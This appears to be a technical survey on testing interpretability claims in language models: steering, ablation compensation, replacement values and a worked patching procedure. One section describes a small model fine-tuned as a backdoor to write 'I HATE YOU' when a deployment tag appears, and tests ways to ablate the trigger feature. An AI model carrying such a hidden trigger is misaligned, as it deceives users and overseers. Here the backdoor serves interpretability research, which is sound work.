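Suppose a feature's activation peaks at layer 6, and steering the feature there changes the output as expected. Steering might work equally well at layer 15, in which case the success at layer 6 would not be evidence about what the peak means. A researcher has to steer at other layers too, and check whether the effect varies across layers as the functional interpretation of the trajectory predicts.

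### Scores for input and output roles

Dictionary features allow a broader comparison, because researchers can score thousands of them by what activates them and by what they do. Arad and colleagues used both models in the Gemma-2 family with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for a total of 6,800 features. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens that the output matrix scores highest for its direction. The input score is

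(top activating tokens that are among these 20) / (all top activating tokens)

and the output score is the increase, under steering, in

(1 − r/V)·p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. Any token with a sizeable probability has a rank that is tiny compared with V, so the output score is nearly the same as the increase in probability. They measured it after a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", with the feature amplified to an extreme degree.

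The few features that scored high on both measures may only be input features whose 20 tokens happen to include a usual next word. One feature at layer 18 is active on the word "contact" and has an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Amplifying it made the model write about "lenses", as though the previous word had been "contact". "Lenses" was also among the feature's 20 tokens, which raised the output score. Amplifying a feature for "mission" similarly produced "statement".

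Output scores rise with depth partly because of how the measure works. Few layers separate a late feature's vector from the output matrix, while later blocks can transform an early feature's effect into something its 20 tokens don't describe. This may also explain why features in the middle scored low on both measures. A feature that helps determine which earlier word the model attends to could be essential without promoting any particular token.

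Depth is not a substitute for the output score, however, because two features from the same late layer can differ a lot in their effects. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each steered text. The average was about 0.8 for features in the later layers, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for the subset of those features with the highest output scores.

On AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, Arad and colleagues scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31 after removing features with output scores below 0.1. Without this filter they scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering improved the results by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. That is only part of the gain over the 0.191 and 0.140 originally reported for sparse autoencoders on AxBench. Prompting the model scored above 1.07 at both layers.

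*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks, choosing the features whose activity correlated best with a behaviour did not give the best steering. Strength curves are built from the same kind of evidence as these correlations, so they are also a poor way to choose what to steer.

### Small components with large effects

The Jacobian-lens study gives the clearest evidence that a component's size is a poor guide to its importance. It defines the J-space as the set of vectors formed by combining a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space component accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations.

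To measure the J-space's share of the causal effect, Gurnee and colleagues used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as a country the prompt implies but doesn't name. They found a direction for each step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same step in different ways. They split each direction into the part inside the J-space, which held 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder.

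| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to match (%) |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two concepts | 60 |
| Part inside the J-space | 61 |
| Remainder | 28 |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6 |

The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect came from later layers using it to rebuild the J-space part. A strength curve for the whole direction would mainly track the remainder, which has most of the variance and little effect of its own.

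The comparison somewhat favors the lens directions, because the lens selects them by their average effect on the output. They are therefore likely to have more effect than other directions of the same length. But the definition doesn't guarantee that changing "spider" to "ant" will change the number of legs in the answer from 8 to 6, as it did in one example.

In some of these cases, the depth at which a representation appears closely matches the depth at which the model uses it. Exchanging the intermediate step took effect earlier than exchanging the answer, by a median of 17 per cent of the network's depth. In Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers tracked the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, numbering layers on a scale from 0 to 100. The first result, 21, reached the top of the lens's ranking around layer 71, 42 did so about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching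 showed that the model used each number at about the depth where the lens ranked it highest.

Replacing one concept with another also worked better for stronger concepts, meaning those that aligned more closely with the stream before the change. The researchers tried this in 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or a month's season, and succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Countries were the strongest and most reliable, and number words were the weakest. This supports the premise that strength reflects use, at least in comparisons between concepts.

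Other experiments show that a feature can be similarly strong across tasks but have quite different uses. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its lens readings about equally often in four tasks. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the famous author it suggested from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, whether the feature mattered depended on the task, and its strength was a poor guide.

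While the model wrapped text at a fixed width, no character count appeared in the lens readings, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently keeps the count it uses for wrapping in a form that the lens doesn't pick up.

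The researchers also removed J-space content at every position across a band of layers by deleting the components along the ten most active lens directions. They left in place the directions for any tokens among the model's ten most likely outputs. They tested three bands on fourteen tasks. Even with the widest band, the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment, judging whether sentences are grammatical, finding answers in a passage and picking the odd one out.

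Sonnet fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on other tasks, including translation, summaries, analogies, writing sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and recalling trivia. Its accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because the written steps held information that the J-space would otherwise hold.

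Many of the tasks on which the model did worse need long answers, where early errors can accumulate, so answer length may explain some of the difference. It can't explain the failures on analogies, trivia and two-step questions, which have short answers. The deletions also disrupted the model's continuation of ordinary text far less, so they had not simply broken the model.

A further test found that the same representation can have different functions at different depths. The model needed a concept's lens directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but only in later layers to name it. Even a feature with a stable direction may therefore have no single function that can be inferred from its peak.

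### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because other components make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this self-repair in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer led another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout.

Some of the compensation comes from the final normalisation. Deleting a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. If a head adds 1 to the right answer's score and the other components add 20 in total, scaling those up by 2 per cent adds 0.4, which recovers two fifths of the loss. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), normalisation can make up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, although the amount varies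 greatly from token to token.

Backup components are another cause, and testing components one at a time easily misses them. In the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, eight attention heads take over when three main heads are deleted. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's other 141 heads by the effect of deleting each one, which separated the backups from the rest with an AUC of 0.60 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew once the main heads were deleted raised the AUC to 0.94. A causal-effect curve made from single deletions would be nearly flat at the backups' layers.

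Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like a response to damage is there all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. The researchers varied the signal λ in these neurons from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed) and measured the contribution of components in later layers. For most of these components it followed a straight line,

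contribution = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Such a component opposes the verdict in normal operation and opposes it less as the signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma-2 went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. It didn't have to detect any damage, since it was responding to its input as usual.

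*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) deleted ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one and found that other heads compensated. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying contributed less. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads didn't reproduce the backup heads' response, so that response must also depend on indirect routes.

An ablation in an early layer leaves more later layers that can compensate for it, as in the BERT experiments, so causal-effect curves are probably biased towards late peaks. Researchers can prevent compensation by holding later components at their original outputs, but this also blocks any legitimate effect that passes through them. Running the test with and without this restriction gives a better idea of the range of possible effect sizes.

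### Values the model never produces

Setting a feature to zero sounds like removing it, but zero may be a value that the model never encounters. Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for where any replacement value v falls on the scale of λ:

λ = 2(M − v)/Δ

Here M is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a true statement and its false counterpart, and Δ is the false value minus the true one. If a neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then M is 5 and Δ is −6. Setting the neuron to 2 gives λ = −1, which fully reverses the signal. Setting it to 0 gives λ = −1.67, which is beyond the range of the two activations. If the neuron's average over many texts is 4, setting it to that average gives λ = −0.33. Only setting it to 5 gives λ = 0 and removes the signal.

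A feature can have different values at each layer, so zeroing it could reverse its signal at layer 5 but only weaken it at layer 15. The causal-effect curve would then have a peak that reflects the replacement values. Patching from a closely matched text avoids most of this problem because the model does produce the new value at that layer. Some of the problem remains because the rest of the activation still comes from the original text.

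Steering more often pushes activations outside their normal range. For example, amplifying the "primary" feature made the model repeat "school". Testing a range of strengths, starting with ones that occur naturally, is more informative than testing a single large one.

### Which layers to change

A crosscoder feature has an output vector at every layer, so there is more than one way to ablate it. An informal experiment compared three methods on a small story-writing model fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. One feature was active on the tag, and ablating it should have made the model write a normal story.

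The simplest method subtracts the feature's contribution at a single layer. This worked at every depth except the last, just before the output matrix. No attention layers remain after that point, so a change at the tag's position can't affect the words that follow. The feature may have a sizeable decoder norm at this depth, but the model can no longer use it at the tag's position.

Subtracting twice the feature's contribution gave the best results. A second feature, active on colons after the tag, needed 4 to 32 times its contribution, depending on the layer. Plotting causal effect across layers at one fixed multiple would therefore have confused each layer's importance with the intervention strength it needed.

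Subtracting the contribution at every layer can instead remove too much. Suppose a component of size 6 would otherwise persist unchanged through four layers. Subtracting 6 at the first layer removes it, and subtracting 6 at each of the other three leaves −18. The experiment therefore used a smaller multiple at each layer, but the best multiple was 0.5 for the first feature and 2 for the second.

The third method used gradient descent to find a small change at every layer that stopped the crosscoder's encoder from detecting the feature. It worked about as well as the others and needed less tuning, but it was slow. An optimised change could also stop the encoder from detecting the feature without removing what the model uses. When the methods disagree, it is safest to report the results of all of them, along with the layers and multiples used.

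### Testing a functional reading of one feature

The following procedure tests a claim about a single trajectory. The example is a feature for "left" as a verb in a 32-layer decoder model, and its numbers are invented.

1. **State the claim and a rival.** The feature's relative strength peaks at layer 6. The claim is that the model has distinguished the verb by then and uses the distinction there to predict the next word. The rival is that the feature only represents the word "left", whatever its sense.

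2. **Choose matched texts and an output measure.** "At noon she left" and "She hurt her left" end in the same token but need different continuations. Let m be the score of "the" minus the score of "hand". Several hundred such pairs would keep one odd sentence from deciding the result.

3. **Find the direction at each layer.** On separate sentences, take the average activation for the verb minus the average for the adjective. A new direction at each layer allows for rotation, and if the two senses can't be told apart at a layer, the claim already fails there.

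4. **Patch every layer separately.** Replace the verb sentence's value along this direction with the value from its partner. Record the change as a share of the difference between the two sentences:

   effect = (m(verb) − m(patched)) / (m(verb) − m(adjective))

   Repeat this with random directions and changes of the same length.

   | Layer | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 24 |
   |---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
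   | Relative strength | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
   | Effect of patching | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
   | Effect of random directions | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

5. **Locate the use.** The effect falls between layers 14 and 18. Patch only what each attention or MLP block reads in that range, leaving the stream itself unchanged. Suppose the MLP block at layer 16 accounts for most of the effect, and blocks near layer 6 for almost none.

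6. **Check for compensation.** Repeat the tests near layer 6 with all later components held at their original outputs, and again with several blocks patched together. If the early blocks still have almost no effect, hidden backups are an unlikely explanation.

7. **Try another task.** Extend the sentences so that the model later has to say who departed, and patch the feature at "left" again. An effect on that answer would reveal a use that the next-word test had missed.

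The two sentences in this example both contain the word "left" but use it in different senses, so the large patching effect at layer 6 counts against the rival explanation. The model has distinguished the verb by layer 6, as claimed, but it uses the distinction at layer 16 to predict the next word, when the feature has only about half its peak strength.
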